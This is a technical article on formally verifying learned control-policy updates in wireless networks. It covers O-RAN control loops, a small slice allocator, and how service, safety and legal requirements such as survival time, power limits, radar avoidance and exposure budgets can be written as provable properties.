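# Formal Verification of Learned Policy Updates in Safety-Critical Wireless Networks

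## Learned radio control and what a policy update changes

A mobile network makes frequent control decisions, such as how strongly to transmit, which phone to serve next, when to hand a moving user over to another mast, and how much capacity to reserve for each service. Engineers have usually handled these decisions by writing rules or solving an optimisation problem. A newer approach uses a learned policy, a trained model (usually a neural network) that maps measurements of the radio network to a control action. The model's performance declines as traffic and surroundings change, so the operator retrains it and deploys the new version. A policy update is any replacement of a deployed policy with a changed one. Formally verifying an update means proving, before the replacement, that the new version stays within a stated limit in every situation in a stated range, or finding a situation in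 which it does not.

Formally verified policy updates are most needed where a link carries control traffic for a vehicle, a machine or an emergency service. *Large Model Enabled Embodied Intelligence for 6G Integrated Perception, Communication, and Computation* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) surveys plans for base stations that run on large AI models and lists "formally verified policy updates for mission-critical links" among the key challenges. Its conclusion calls for formally verifiable policy execution that respects quality-of-service, safety and legal constraints, but the paper gives no method. The only reference cited beside the challenge is, judging by its title, about federated offline reinforcement learning, which trains on logged data from several sites without pooling it.

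### The radio network and its control loops

A base station is the fixed radio equipment that connects phones and other devices in one area, called a cell, to the rest of the network. Its scheduler assigns spectrum to users in resource blocks, which are groups of twelve adjacent narrow frequency channels, for time slots of a millisecond or less. The number of blocks is limited, so giving one user more usually leaves fewer for the others.

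Operators run different services over the same blocks. To keep them apart, operators can divide the network into slices. Each slice is a share of capacity for users with similar needs, and a service-level agreement (SLA) states the performance it must get. The most demanding slices carry ultra-reliable low-latency communication (URLLC), the service class meant for control traffic. *SliceWise* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists industrial automation, remote healthcare and autonomous systems as its uses. Late packets in these uses can stop a machine, and how soon depends on the application's survival time, which is how long it can go without an expected message.

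For a long time a base station was one vendor's integrated product, which left little room for anyone else's control software. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry consortium, publishes specifications that split the base station into parts with open interfaces between them and add a RAN intelligent controller (RIC), a platform that hosts control applications. There are two control loops, which Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, describe in a survey of the field:

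- The slower loop takes more than one second. Its applications, rApps, run in the operator's management system, work on aggregated measurements and set longer-term guidance such as priorities among slices.
- The faster loop takes between 10 milliseconds and one second. Its applications, xApps, run nearer the base stations, subscribe to their measurements and send control commands back.

Researchers have also proposed dApps, which would run inside the base station and make decisions in under 10 milliseconds, but the O-RAN specifications do not yet treat them as a standard tier. The scheduler's slot-by-slot choices are too fast for an xApp, but an xApp can set a slice's quota for the scheduler to work within. Each base station advertises the functions it supports, and an xApp can read and set only what those functions allow. This helps verification because it gives the policy a declared list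 of inputs and outputs.

### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

Most of the learned controllers in this field come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step *t* the learner observes the state of the network, takes an action and receives a number, the reward *r*ₜ. Training looks for a policy π with a high expected return

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

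where γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. In slice control the state typically holds queue lengths, channel quality, traffic demand and recent SLA violations. The action is a quota or an admission decision. The reward is often a weighted sum of throughput, delay, energy use and penalties for broken agreements.

There are two common ways to learn a policy from rewards. A value-based method trains the network to estimate the return of each possible action, and the policy takes the action with the highest estimate. A policy-gradient method adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. With either method, the learner tries some unpromising actions during training to find out what they do. This exploration usually stops once the agent is in service. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) observe in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* that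 deployed agents in networking mostly run deterministically, so the same input always gives the same action. A verifier can then treat the policy as a fixed function, whatever algorithm produced it.

Because J is an average, a good training score guarantees little. A violation that happens in one situation in a million barely changes the score, and a large enough gain in throughput can outweigh a penalty. Lu and colleagues point out that different reward weights can change the learned policy substantially, and that papers rarely report how sensitive their results are to the weights. The policy also acts on incomplete and slightly old information, because measurements reach the RIC only after sampling, aggregation and transport.

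SliceWise, from November 2026, is a typical recent controller. Several cooperating agents decide which users to admit, which slice each user joins and how many resources each user gets. They use neural networks that retain information about past traffic. Wu and colleagues report that SliceWise substantially reduced delay violations and packet drops in simulation. Maximising an average should produce such a reduction, but the result does not show whether some traffic pattern still causes a run of violations.

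### CMARS, a slice allocator small enough to write out

CMARS is a simpler agent, and Zangooei and colleagues have run several verification tools on it. It decides how many resource blocks one slice gets, with the aim of using as few blocks as possible while every slice still meets its SLA. It reads 19 numbers, which cover:

- the slice's recent rate of SLA violations;
- the average signal-to-noise ratio between users and the base station, per slice;
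- the radio resources available;
- the demand from other slices, as a count of Internet-of-Things users and the average traffic of constant-rate and variable-rate users.

All the inputs lie between 0 and 1 after scaling. The version with two hidden layers then computes

h₁ = max(0, W₁x + b₁),  h₂ = max(0, W₂h₁ + b₂),  z = W₃h₂ + b₃,

and π(x) is the allocation whose entry in z is largest. Each hidden layer has 32 neurons. The vector z has 15 or 30 entries, one for each possible allocation, and there is also a version with three hidden layers.

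The smallest version has 2,191 parameters and the largest has 3,742. The first layer has 640 (19 × 32 weights and 32 biases), each further hidden layer adds 1,056, and the output layer adds 495 or 990. These networks are tiny by the standards of current AI, and about the right size for seeing what exact methods can do.

### Kinds of update

Retraining is the simplest kind of update. It changes the weights, potentially all 2,191 of them, but not the architecture. An operator can retrain on a schedule or when the inputs or performance drift. Lu and colleagues found no O-RAN study of learned controllers that compares the two approaches, so there is little evidence on how often operators should retrain.

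Fine-tuning starts from an existing model and changes less. With low-rank adapters, for example, the trainer freezes the main weights and adjusts only small added matrices. Li and colleagues envisage each base station personalising a large shared model in this way, with only kilobytes of changes. This saves computation and traffic but multiplies the verifier's work, because every base station then runs its own function.

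Compressing a policy produces a different function, even though the aim is to preserve its behaviour. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, pruning removes some of them, and distillation trains a smaller network to imitate a larger one. A proof about the original policy therefore does not carry over to the compressed one unless someone also bounds the difference between them. According to Lu and colleagues, there are still few direct evaluations of compressed policies inside xApps.

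A redesign changes what the policy reads or sets. Increasing the number of allocations in CMARS from 15 to 30 doubles the output layer, and any property that refers to the old allocations needs restating. Hardware can force such a change. *From Agentification to Self-Evolving Agentic AI for Wireless Networks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a drone base station that gains cameras and a fixed antenna that is replaced by a movable one, so the controller has to choose a position as well as a beam direction.

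The same paper also proposes agents that update themselves. A team of language models would collect experience, revise models, tools and workflows, and redeploy the result without human intervention. Falling performance, new data, new hardware or a new model architecture could start the cycle. In the paper's case study, the agents turned a fixed-antenna optimiser into a movable-antenna one and restored degraded performance by up to 52%.

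*Conversational Orchestration for Organic 6G* (Shokrnezhad and Taleb, 2026) proposes a milder approach called the shadow update. A language model with seven billion parameters, nearly two million times as many as the largest CMARS, decides where to place services across a network. A copy trains offline on the logged decisions and from time to time replaces the working model. The paper's simulation gives a fair reason to update the model. When the goal switched from balancing load to minimising delay, performance fell and stayed low without updates but recovered with shadow updates. Proving a property before each swap would mean producing proofs as fast as the updates arrive and, for the self-modifying agents, without a person available to restate the property.

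### How a new version enters service

O-RAN defines a lifecycle for machine-learning models that consists of data collection, training, validation, publication in a catalogue, deployment and continuous operation, during which monitoring can lead to retraining or replacement. The 2026 specifications add a service for managing models over A1, the interface between the slower and faster RICs.

3GPP, the body that writes the mobile standards, covered data collection and signalling for machine learning in the radio access network in its Release 18. That release also studied learned functions on the air interface, such as channel feedback, beam management and positioning. The lifecycle in that study includes activating, deactivating, switching and monitoring models, and falling back to a conventional algorithm. Release 19 continued this work, and Release 20 has study items on native AI support.

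Before giving a newly trained policy full control, engineers can run it in a simulator, in a digital twin (a virtual copy of the network updated with live measurements) or on a testbed. They can then deploy it in shadow mode, where the old and new policies receive the same live observations but only the old one acts. Shadow mode exposes timing failures, unsupported actions and disagreements between the versions. It cannot show how the new policy's actions would have affected the network, because they are not carried out. In the next stage, a limited rollout, engineers monitor rewards, service measurements and inference time, and keep an earlier validated version ready for rollback.

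Lu and colleagues find no common O-RAN conventions for promoting a policy from one stage to the next or for rolling one back. They propose that every learned xApp or rApp should come with a descriptor that includes its safety constraints, intended scope, latency budget and fallback policy. A verifier could take much of its input from this descriptor.

In 2026, there was little public evidence about learned control in live networks. Online training in O-RAN research usually takes place in simulators, emulators or controlled testbeds, and large public sets of production decision logs are scarce. Lu and colleagues say that end-to-end evidence is limited for deployed controllers that keep adapting.

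In *Agentic AI for Ultra-Modern Networks*, Singh, Bhat and colleagues (2025), a team led from Samsung, criticise current workflows for letting policies into the network without independent verification. They simulated the risk with two neighbouring cells, A with 120 users and B with 80. Up to 90 more users then arrived in A, and a learned predictor could propose moving as many as half of A's users to B. Just before the likely moment of deployment, they cut B's capacity to 60%, a condition absent from the training data. Deploying the proposal directly improved A but made B unstable. In a second run, a separate component protected B by simulating the proposal on current measurements and blocking it if B would exceed 85% of its resource blocks. They call this component a "verifier", but it performs a test that compares one forecast with one simulation, which is useful as long as the simulator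 models B correctly.

### Testing and proof

Testing checks a policy only on chosen inputs, while a proof covers every input in a region, including those nobody thought of. Exhaustive testing is impractical even for CMARS, which has 19 inputs. Trying every combination of ten values per input would take 10¹⁹ evaluations, or over 300,000 years at a million per second, and would still leave the points in between untested. Formal verification instead reasons about whole ranges of inputs at once. A verification method is sound if it never accepts a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether a property holds.

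Parra-Ullauri, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Lifecycle Management of Trustworthy AI Models in 6G Networks*, combine both kinds of check in one pipeline. Their model is a classifier with 25 inputs and three layers of 64 neurons that distinguishes two types of application traffic. It was right 99% of the time on test data. They then computed guaranteed bounds on its outputs under a small disturbance of the inputs (the paper gives the size as 0.05% in one place and 0.05 in another). The bounds for the two classes stayed separate for only about half of the correctly classified samples.

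The gap between 99% test accuracy and provable stability on half the samples may partly reflect the limits of the bounding method. The method is sound but incomplete, so overlapping bounds mean only that it found no proof, and many of those samples may be stable. The guarantees also hold only around individual test samples, not in the space between them. The experiment shows that high test accuracy and provable stability are separate quantities. In this pipeline, an operator can see both before deciding whether to publish a model as an xApp.

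Parra-Ullauri and colleagues note that current formal verification methods may not scale to large networks, may accept only certain architectures, and can make it hard to express the intended requirement. Testing can handle large models, but good coverage takes a lot of effort, and testing cannot guarantee that a requirement holds. Lu and colleagues report that direct verification of neural xApp policies is less developed than verification of simplified models of their behaviour.

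### What a proof about an update needs

A proof needs the policy, a property, assumptions about the surroundings, and a check that engineers can repeat at each update.

The verified policy must match the deployed one exactly, including its weights, input scaling, number format and rule for picking an action. Small mismatches are easy to introduce. Besides CMARS, Zangooei and colleagues studied Aurora, a learned controller of internet sending rates. Many verification tools cannot handle Aurora's original activation functions, so the researchers used a version retrained with different ones. The retrained version performs comparably, but a proof about it does not guarantee anything about the original.

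A property is a statement that is either true or false over a stated set of situations. For CMARS one might ask that it never allocates more blocks than are free:

for every x in X, π(x) ≤ M · x_free,

where M is the total number of blocks and x_free is the input that reports the free ones as a fraction of M. Nothing in the layers of CMARS enforces this. It holds if the trained weights happen to make it hold, and the next set of weights may not. "The slice gets good service" is not yet a property, because it fixes neither a measure nor a limit.

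The first assumption is the operating region X, the set of input ranges over which the claim should hold. This can be enough for a claim about one decision, but a claim about packets arriving in time also needs assumptions about the channel, the traffic, the measurement delay and the behaviour of every other controller that draws on the same blocks. Those controllers are updated too, so a new version of a neighbouring xApp can break an assumption and invalidate the proof even when the policy itself has not changed.

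Zangooei and colleagues tested Pensieve, a video-streaming agent, at intervals during its training to see whether a rise in measured throughput could make it choose a much lower picture quality. They split the question into six sub-questions and gave each to automatic solvers. More training improved the policy's behavior overall, and the share of proved answers grew. But some sub-questions that the solvers had settled as safe became unsafe at a later checkpoint, with real counterexamples.

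## Quality-of-service requirements that can be written as properties

Safety requirements usually concern a machine, such as a vehicle that must stay on its path or a robot arm that must keep clear of people. The network carries the machine's commands. To turn a safety requirement into a property of the network, an engineer has to work out which patterns of lost and late messages the machine can tolerate without violating the requirement.

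### From a safe machine to a limit on lost messages

Let x be a machine's distance from its intended position, in arbitrary units, and suppose that anything beyond 0.5 in either direction is dangerous. A controller at the other end of a radio link sends a command u at regular intervals. From one interval to the next, the position changes to

x′ = 1.1x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1,

where w is a disturbance such as a gust or a bump. The factor 1.1 means that the machine drifts away from its position if nobody corrects it. A command that arrives on time sets u = −1.1x, which cancels the drift and leaves only the disturbance. If the command is lost or late, u = 0.

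Right after a received command, x is at most 0.1. Each loss multiplies the worst case by 1.1 and adds another 0.1.

| Losses in a row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible distance | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.331 | 0.464 | 0.611 |

So the machine can tolerate three losses in a row but not four. This calculation is a proof because it covers every disturbance within the bound, but the result may not hold if disturbances exceed it. If disturbances could reach 0.15, the distance would be just under 0.5 after two losses and 0.696 after three, so the machine could tolerate only two.

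The number of consecutive losses a machine can tolerate determines its survival time. In ETSI's *5G; Service requirements for cyber-physical control applications in vertical domains* (2024), the European edition of 3GPP's specification TS 22.104, survival time starts when an expected message misses its deadline. Engineers can state it as a period or as a number of consecutive losses. If commands are due every 10 milliseconds, the example machine has a survival time of 30 milliseconds.

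A weakly hard constraint is more general and allows at most m losses in any K consecutive messages. For the example machine, m = 3 and K = 4. This is equivalent to the survival-time requirement because a single received command undoes all the accumulated drift.

The two requirements differ when motor force is limited, as it is in real machines. Suppose that u cannot exceed 0.3 in either direction. After three losses the distance can be 0.464, and the next command reduces it only to 0.311. Two more losses raise it to 0.586, which is unsafe even though there were never four losses in a row, so a survival time alone is not enough. Allowing three losses in any five messages is also unsafe, because three losses, two received commands and three more losses end at 0.519. Allowing three in any six is safe, because after three losses the machine always gets the three commands it needs to recover fully.

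### Independent losses and bursts

If the link loses 1% of messages and losses are independent, the probability of losing four consecutive messages is 0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸. The machine receives 100 messages a second, so a run of four losses would begin about once every 12 days. For such a run to occur only once every ten years, the loss rate would have to fall to about 0.24%.

Losses on a radio link are rarely independent. The signal reaches the receiver along several paths, and the reflections reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. This variation, called fading, changes over roughly half a wavelength, which is about 4 centimetres at 3.5 GHz. A robot moving at one metre per second covers that distance in 43 milliseconds. Four consecutive messages can easily fall in the same fade, and a robot that stops where the signal is weak may stay in the fade much longer.

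If the average loss rate stays at 1% but each loss is followed by another with probability 0.5, the probability of losing four given consecutive messages is 0.01 × 0.5³ = 0.00125, which is 125,000 times the earlier figure. A run of four losses then begins about every 16 seconds. ETSI also cautions that uncorrelated packet errors are often an unrealistic assumption.

The learned policy can itself cause bursts. An xApp that sets a slice's quota every 100 milliseconds fixes the conditions for ten consecutive messages to the example machine, so a quota that is too small may make many of them late. An average loss rate measured under the old policy is therefore a poor predictor of runs of losses under a new one, even if the average stays the same.

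### Requirements in TS 22.104

The specification gives requirements for dozens of industrial, medical and electricity-grid uses. The table shows some of the requirements for periodic messages. The losses column comes from dividing the survival time by the interval between messages.

| Use | Interval between messages | Survival time | Tolerable losses in a row | Availability | Mean time between failures |
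|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion control | 1 ms | 1 ms | 1 | 99.9999% to 99.999999% | about 10 years |
| Mobile robots | 1 to 50 ms | 1 interval | 1 | above 99.9999% | about 10 years |
| Closed-loop process control | 10 ms or more | 0 | 0 | 99.9999% to 99.999999% | at least 1 year |
| Replacing a fast wired link | up to 1 ms | 3 intervals | 3 | 99.9999% to 99.999999% | about 10 years |
| Emergency stop on a mobile panel | 8 ms | 16 ms | 2 | 99.999999% | 1 day |
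| Plant asset management | 100 ms to 60 s | at least 3 intervals | 3 or more | 99.99% | at least 1 week |

For most of these uses, the latency must be shorter than the interval between messages. A few also have a minimum latency. For example, a machine that labels moving objects may act as soon as a message arrives, so a message that arrives too early is also an error.

Availability here means the share of time the communication service is up. The service counts as down only once the survival time has run out. An availability of 99.9999% allows about 32 seconds of downtime a year. A requirement on the mean time between failures limits how often the service goes down, however short each outage is.

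A verifier needs both figures, because a network can meet one and badly miss the other. For example, a motion control system might send a message every millisecond and tolerate one loss, but not two in a row. ETSI calculates that, if losses are independent, delivering 99.9% of packets on time is enough for 99.9999% availability, since the probability of two losses in a row is one in a million. But at a thousand messages a second, two losses in a row occur about every 17 minutes, and each time the machine may stop. Ten years between failures would require a loss rate below two in a million. For the emergency stop, the availability figure is stricter, because a single outage lasting one 8-millisecond interval uses up nine days' allowed downtime.

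The number of tolerable losses is partly a design choice. When several robots carry a fragile workpiece together, the application needs fresh information about every 5 milliseconds and tolerates no loss. The specification lets the robots send the same information two or three times at correspondingly shorter intervals, so they can lose one or two of the messages. This repetition uses more radio capacity, and it helps less when a fade blocks all the copies.

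The requirements also have conditions. For example, the motion-control figures in the table apply to 40-byte messages and at most 50 devices, moving at up to 75 km/h in a space of 50 by 10 by 10 metres. Such conditions can be used directly as part of a proof's operating region, but the proof then doesn't cover networks outside them, such as one with 60 devices.

Whether a property holds also depends on where delivery is measured. 3GPP uses "reliability" to mean the share of packets delivered on time between the network's two end nodes, while availability is measured at the interfaces where applications hand over and collect their messages. In an example from ETSI, all packets reach the far node on time but get stuck there, so reliability is 100% and availability is zero. A property about packets in the radio network would hold in this case, even though the machine received nothing.

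### Black channels and stopping safely

Industrial safety engineering has long assumed that networks fail. The standard IEC 61784-3, part of IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2024), builds on the black channel principle. A black channel is a communication system containing parts with no evidence of design or validation under IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. The devices at the two ends perform the safety functions. Control Design's *The Hidden Safety Network* explains that this lets engineers reuse ordinary network hardware and change only the end devices, adding a safety layer above the normal communication software.

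The safety layer has to detect messages that are corrupted, repeated, out of order, lost, delayed, inserted, wrongly addressed or disguised as safety messages. Its tools include sequence numbers, time stamps, checksums and a time expectation, which means that a valid message must arrive before a timer in the receiver runs out. If the timer runs out, the device moves the machine to a safe state, usually by stopping it.

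The numerical targets concern errors that the safety layer fails to detect. For safety integrity level 3, a demanding grade in IEC 61508, Control Global's *The Hidden Network* gives the usual limit as a 10⁻⁷ probability of dangerous failure per hour for the whole safety function. If communication may account for 1% of that, its limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour. A learned policy that starves a slice mainly causes loss and delay, both of which the receiver's timer detects. A bad policy update therefore reduces availability more often than safety, provided the safety layer works.

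A brief network outage can cause long machine downtime, because a machine may take much longer to restart than the network takes to recover. In the example with independent losses, the service goes down for about 10 milliseconds every 12 days, an availability of 99.999999%. If a technician needs ten minutes to restart the machine each time, the machine's availability is only about 99.94%. With the bursts described above, the machine would hardly run at all.

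The stop also has to come early enough. Triggering the brake at the fourth missed deadline can keep the example machine safe only if the brake acts at once. If the brake needs one interval to take hold, the device must trigger it at the third missed deadline, so the network may lose only two messages in a row without causing a stop.

Some machines are dangerous to stop. A drone cannot switch off its motors in the air, and a car that brakes to a halt in a fast lane may be hit from behind. A surgical robot that freezes during a cut leaves the surgeon with an urgent problem. In a chemical process, stopping a cooling pump can be worse than letting it run. Some protection relays compare the currents at the two ends of a power line over a communication link. When the link fails, they can either disconnect a healthy line or risk leaving a faulty one connected.

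In such cases the machine needs a local controller that can land the drone or pull the car over without the network. If it has none, or if that controller can control the machine only for a short time, the limit on consecutive losses becomes a safety requirement on the network, and a proof about the learned policy matters much more.

### Four forms of service property

Requirements like these take four mathematical forms, which differ in how much of the network a proof has to include.

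The simplest is a floor on one decision:

for every x in X, π(x) ≥ b(x).

Here x is the policy's input (no longer the machine's position), X is the operating region, π(x) is the number of resource blocks the policy gives the slice in each time slot, and b(x) is the number the slice needs. Suppose that 25 robots each have a 40-byte message that must get through within 5 milliseconds. In a one-millisecond slot, a resource block carries 168 symbols. At one bit per symbol, and ignoring signalling overhead, each 320-bit message takes two blocks, so the slice needs 50 blocks over five slots, or 10 per slot. If a weaker signal allows only half a bit per symbol, each message takes four blocks and the slice needs 20 per slot, so b(x) must depend on the measured channel quality. A verifier can check that π(x) ≥ b(x) throughout X using only the policy's weights and the formula for b, without modelling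 what happens next.

A bound over time covers whole runs of the network. Let ℓₙ be 1 if message n is lost or late and 0 otherwise. The weakly hard constraint is then

for every possible run and every n, ℓₙ + ℓₙ₊₁ + … + ℓₙ₊ₖ₋₁ ≤ m,

where k is the length of the window, called K above. A proof now needs a model of how each decision affects the next situation. Wu, Farooq and colleagues (2026), in *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for O-RAN Control under Stochastic Reward Feedback*, use a typical one. In each interval of length T, the amount of data waiting in a queue changes from Q to

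Q′ = max(Q − rT, 0) + A,

where r is the data rate and A is the newly arrived data. The rate depends on the allocated bandwidth, the signal and the interference. They estimate latency as Q/r using Little's law, which relates long-run averages. This is reasonable for training a policy, but a proof about every message needs a worst case. If the queue serves messages in order and the rate never falls below some minimum, dividing Q by that minimum gives a valid upper bound on the time needed to clear it. A floor on the policy's decisions can supply this minimum rate, provided that the channel is no worse than assumed.

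The third form is a probability. In the same paper, the requirement for each user is

P(τ ≤ τ_max) ≥ ϱ,

where τ is the latency, τ_max its limit and ϱ the target. The simulations use a limit of one millisecond for URLLC users and a target of 0.99, far below the figures in TS 22.104. Stating the requirement for each user is important, because an average over 1,000 machines can be 99.9% while one of them receives nothing. For a machine with a survival time, it makes more sense to limit the probability of a harmful pattern, such as four losses in a row, than the probability of a single late message.

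A relation between two decisions compares what the policy does in two related situations. Zangooei and colleagues write it as

for every x in X and every allowed change s, f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d,

where f measures the difference between the two actions and d is the tolerance. If f is the size of the difference and s is small, the property is robustness: measurement noise should not change the allocation much. If s moves one input in one direction and f measures the change in the unwanted direction, the property is monotonicity.

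Two monotonicity properties apply to CMARS, the small slice allocator. When the channel gets worse, the slice should not lose more than d blocks, since it needs more of them to carry the same data. When other slices need more, this slice should not gain more than d. The tolerance d is loose, at 8 blocks for the version with 15 possible allocations and 16 for the version with 30. Even so, the larger version violated robustness. In a lightly loaded network, changing the inputs by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 moved the allocation from 3 blocks to 29.

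Relations are useful when engineers cannot specify the right allocation but agree on how it should change. They can also be applied to updates by computing π(x + s) with a different version of the policy. But they do not guarantee service, because a policy that always allocates zero blocks satisfies all of these relations. Zangooei and colleagues note that this is true of constant policies in general. A slice that carries control traffic also needs a minimum allocation.

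### Why 99.9999% is not a property of the policy

If a policy always gives the same action for the same input, any randomness in whether messages arrive late comes from its environment. The same policy can therefore be 99.9999% reliable in one factory and much less reliable in another.

A standard model of fading makes this concrete. In the Rayleigh model, a single transmission fails with probability

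1 − e^(−g/G),

where g is the signal-to-noise ratio that the message needs and G is the average ratio at the receiver. If G is 1,000 times g, about 0.1% of transmissions fail. If a steel rack now cuts the average signal to a tenth, the same allocation with the same transmission settings fails about 1% of the time. A good policy will notice the weaker signal and allocate more blocks, which lowers g by allowing a more robust code, but it cannot remove the randomness that remains.

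Delayed measurements add to it. Wu and colleagues, in the delay-aware study, cut a user's resource blocks to zero on an O-RAN testbed and saw the data rate fall only after a delay. Their formula for reliability accordingly averages over the possible delays:

P(τ ≤ τ_max) = Σ pₖ · P(τ ≤ τ_max given a delay of k steps),

where pₖ is the probability of that delay. Slower reporting can reduce reliability without any change to the policy.

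What an engineer can do is separate the policy's part from the rest. Suppose that a verifier has proved the floor for every input in the operating region X. Then

P(late) ≤ P(x outside X) + P(late and x inside X),

and in the last term the policy is known to allocate enough blocks. Only the floor comes from the proof. Both probabilities have to come from measurements or from a model of the site, and for rare failures the measurements need very large samples. To show a reliability of 99.9999% in this way, the two terms together must stay below one in a million. If one message in 10,000 is sent in conditions outside the operating region, the argument cannot establish more than 99.99%, however good the policy is inside it.

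## Legal limits that can be written as properties

Unlike service requirements, which come from the application using the link, legal limits apply whatever the application, and an operator cannot trade them against throughput. Their wording determines how hard they are to write as properties. A limit in watts is almost a property already. Checking a deadline requires a record of past events, and checking a duty of equal treatment requires comparing two situations. A phrase such as "harmful interference" cannot be checked until somebody defines it numerically.

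### Limits on a single action

Power limits usually apply to the equivalent isotropically radiated power (EIRP), which is the transmitter's power multiplied by the antenna's gain in its strongest direction. In Canada's PCS band, a mobile band near 1.9 GHz, a base station with a channel of at most 1 MHz may radiate 3,280 watts if its antenna stands no more than 300 metres above the average terrain. The limit falls in steps to 160 watts at 2,000 metres, and urban areas have a limit of 1,640 watts. Ghasemi and Guinand (2024), in *Accelerating Radio Spectrum Regulation Workflows with Large Language Models (LLMs)*, got these figures in machine-readable form by asking GPT-4 to find the rules and structure them. As a property, the limit is

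for every x in X, p(x) · g(x) ≤ L(h),

where p is the transmit power, g the gain of the chosen beam, h the antenna's height and L the legal limit. The product matters when a policy chooses both the power and the beam. A 40-watt transmitter with a gain of 40 radiates 1,600 watts, just inside the urban limit. If the policy halves the beam's width in both directions, the gain roughly quadruples and the same 40 watts become 6,400.

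GPT-4's output doesn't specify which power limit applies to an urban antenna at 400 metres. The limit is 1,070 watts under the height rule and 1,640 watts under the urban rule. An engineer can comply with both by using the lower figure. Ghasemi and Guinand, who work at a Canadian government research centre, want people to keep deciding ambiguous cases.

Band edges can also be written as simple inequalities. A carrier with centre frequency f and width w must satisfy f − w/2 ≥ f_low and f + w/2 ≤ f_high. But every transmitter leaks some power outside its channel, and regulators limit this leakage too. In the US band from 3.55 to 3.7 GHz, a base station may leak at most 0.05 milliwatts per megahertz in the first 10 MHz on either side of its channel, and less beyond that. The leakage depends on the amplifier and the filters, so a proof about the policy can only show that the policy stays within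 combinations of power, frequency and width for which the manufacturer has measured acceptable leakage.

Exclusion zones are areas where transmitting on certain frequencies is forbidden. For a fixed mast, the zone reduces to a list of forbidden channels. For a drone base station, position is part of the input x, and the property becomes "for every x whose position lies in the zone, the power on the protected band is zero".

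### Timed duties

Radars have priority in parts of the 5 GHz band, and Wi-Fi or unlicensed mobile equipment may use those parts only while it detects no radar. *Dynamic Spectrum Access*, a 2006 survey by Zhao and Sadler, describes this as an early example of a policy that makes a radio sense and respond. The table gives the main numbers from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules and two other duties of the same kind.

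| Duty | Trigger | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding radar at 5 GHz | The device detects a radar | Normal traffic stops within 200 milliseconds and all transmission within 10 seconds; the channel stays unused for 30 minutes |
| Obeying the database at 3.55 to 3.7 GHz | The database sends a command | The base station stops, moves or changes its power within 60 seconds |
| Renewing permission at 6 GHz | A day passes without contact with the database | The access point stops at 11:59 p.m. on the following day |

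Temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, can express the first duty. Let d be true at the moment when the device detects a radar on a channel, and let t be true whenever it transmits there. Then

G( d → G[10 s, 30 min] ¬t ).

The outer G means "at every moment", and the inner G means "at every moment from 10 seconds to 30 minutes later". Together they mean that whenever the device detects a radar, it does not transmit on that channel from 10 seconds to 30 minutes afterwards. A second formula of the same form covers normal traffic, with an interval that starts at 0.2 seconds.

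The symbol d stands for the detection of a radar, so the formula can hold in every run even if the device misses a real radar and interferes with it. This can happen with devices that pass the FCC's test procedure, which requires them to detect only 60% of the simulated bursts for some radar types. The legal text also lets the device send "intermittent" control signals during the 10 seconds. Because "intermittent" has no exact meaning, the test procedure replaces it with a limit of 60 milliseconds in total.

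The second row of the table covers the Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS). Federal users, mainly naval radars, have first priority in this band, holders of priority licences second and everyone else third. An automated database service called a spectrum access system assigns each base station its frequencies and power. The station must comply with each command within 60 seconds, which is written as G( command → F[0, 60 s] comply ), where F means "at some moment within".

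At 6 GHz, higher-powered access points must get a list of permitted frequencies from a coordination database once a day. An access point that makes contact early on Monday but fails to do so on Tuesday may keep transmitting until the end of Wednesday, so its list can be almost three days old. A property such as "never transmit on a frequency the database has withdrawn" would be stricter than the law, and no policy could satisfy it without constant contact.

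Many timed duties become limits on a single action once the policy's input includes a timer. Let k(x, c) be the time since the device last detected a radar on channel c. For a policy that chooses a channel, the 30-minute rule is then

for every x in X and every channel c, if k(x, c) < 30 minutes then π(x) ≠ c.

A policy without this timer as an input can follow the rule only by luck, because it has no information about what happened 20 minutes ago. Timers don't help when the required reaction is faster than the control loop. An xApp that acts once a second cannot stop traffic within 200 milliseconds, so the base station has to do it.

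### An exposure budget

Limits on human exposure to radio waves apply to averages over time. The EU's 1999 recommendation sets a limit of 10 watts per square metre for the public at the frequencies most 5G networks use, averaged over any six minutes. The FCC averages exposure over 30 minutes for the public and six for workers.

Suppose that a transmitter can send at 200 watts and that keeping people safe at the nearest accessible point requires an average of at most 50 watts over any six minutes. If P(s) is the power at time s, in seconds, the property is

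for every t, ∫ P(s) ds from t − 360 to t ≤ 50 × 360 = 18,000 watt-seconds.

This budget allows 90 seconds at full power. Averaging also lets the operator fence off a much smaller area. With an antenna gain of 100, exposure falls to 10 watts per square metre at about 6.3 metres for 50 watts, compared with 12.6 metres for 200 watts.

Because the limit applies to any six-minute window, a controller that resets its budget every six minutes could violate it. The controller could send at full power for the last 90 seconds of one period and the first 90 seconds of the next. A six-minute window containing both bursts would total 36,000 watt-seconds, twice the limit, although each period on its own complies.

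As with radar, a running total turns this into a limit on each action. If the policy sets the power every second, and E(x) is the energy sent in the previous 359 seconds, the property is p(x) × 1 second ≤ 18,000 − E(x) for every x in X. The proof holds only if the code that maintains the total is correct.

The exposure limit can conflict with a service requirement. After 90 seconds at full power, the transmitter must stay silent for 270 seconds, longer than almost any machine's survival time. If control traffic always needs 10 watts, full power is available for only about 75 seconds in any six minutes. If the users together need more than 50 watts on average over six minutes, no policy can satisfy both requirements. It's worth checking for such conflicts before training or verifying a policy.

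### Priority and equal treatment

US carriers must transmit every wireless 911 call, even from a phone with no valid subscription. For a policy π that decides which users to admit, the property is that π(x) admits the emergency call for every x in the operating region X in which one is waiting. X must include full cells, where the policy has to take capacity from another user. Emergency calls in full cells are probably rare in the training data, so this property is a good candidate for proof rather than testing.

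Equal treatment is a relation between two decisions. The EU's Open Internet Regulation of 2015 requires providers of internet access to treat traffic equally, whatever the sender, content or application. A strict version would be

for every x and x′ in X that differ only in the application, π(x) = π(x′).

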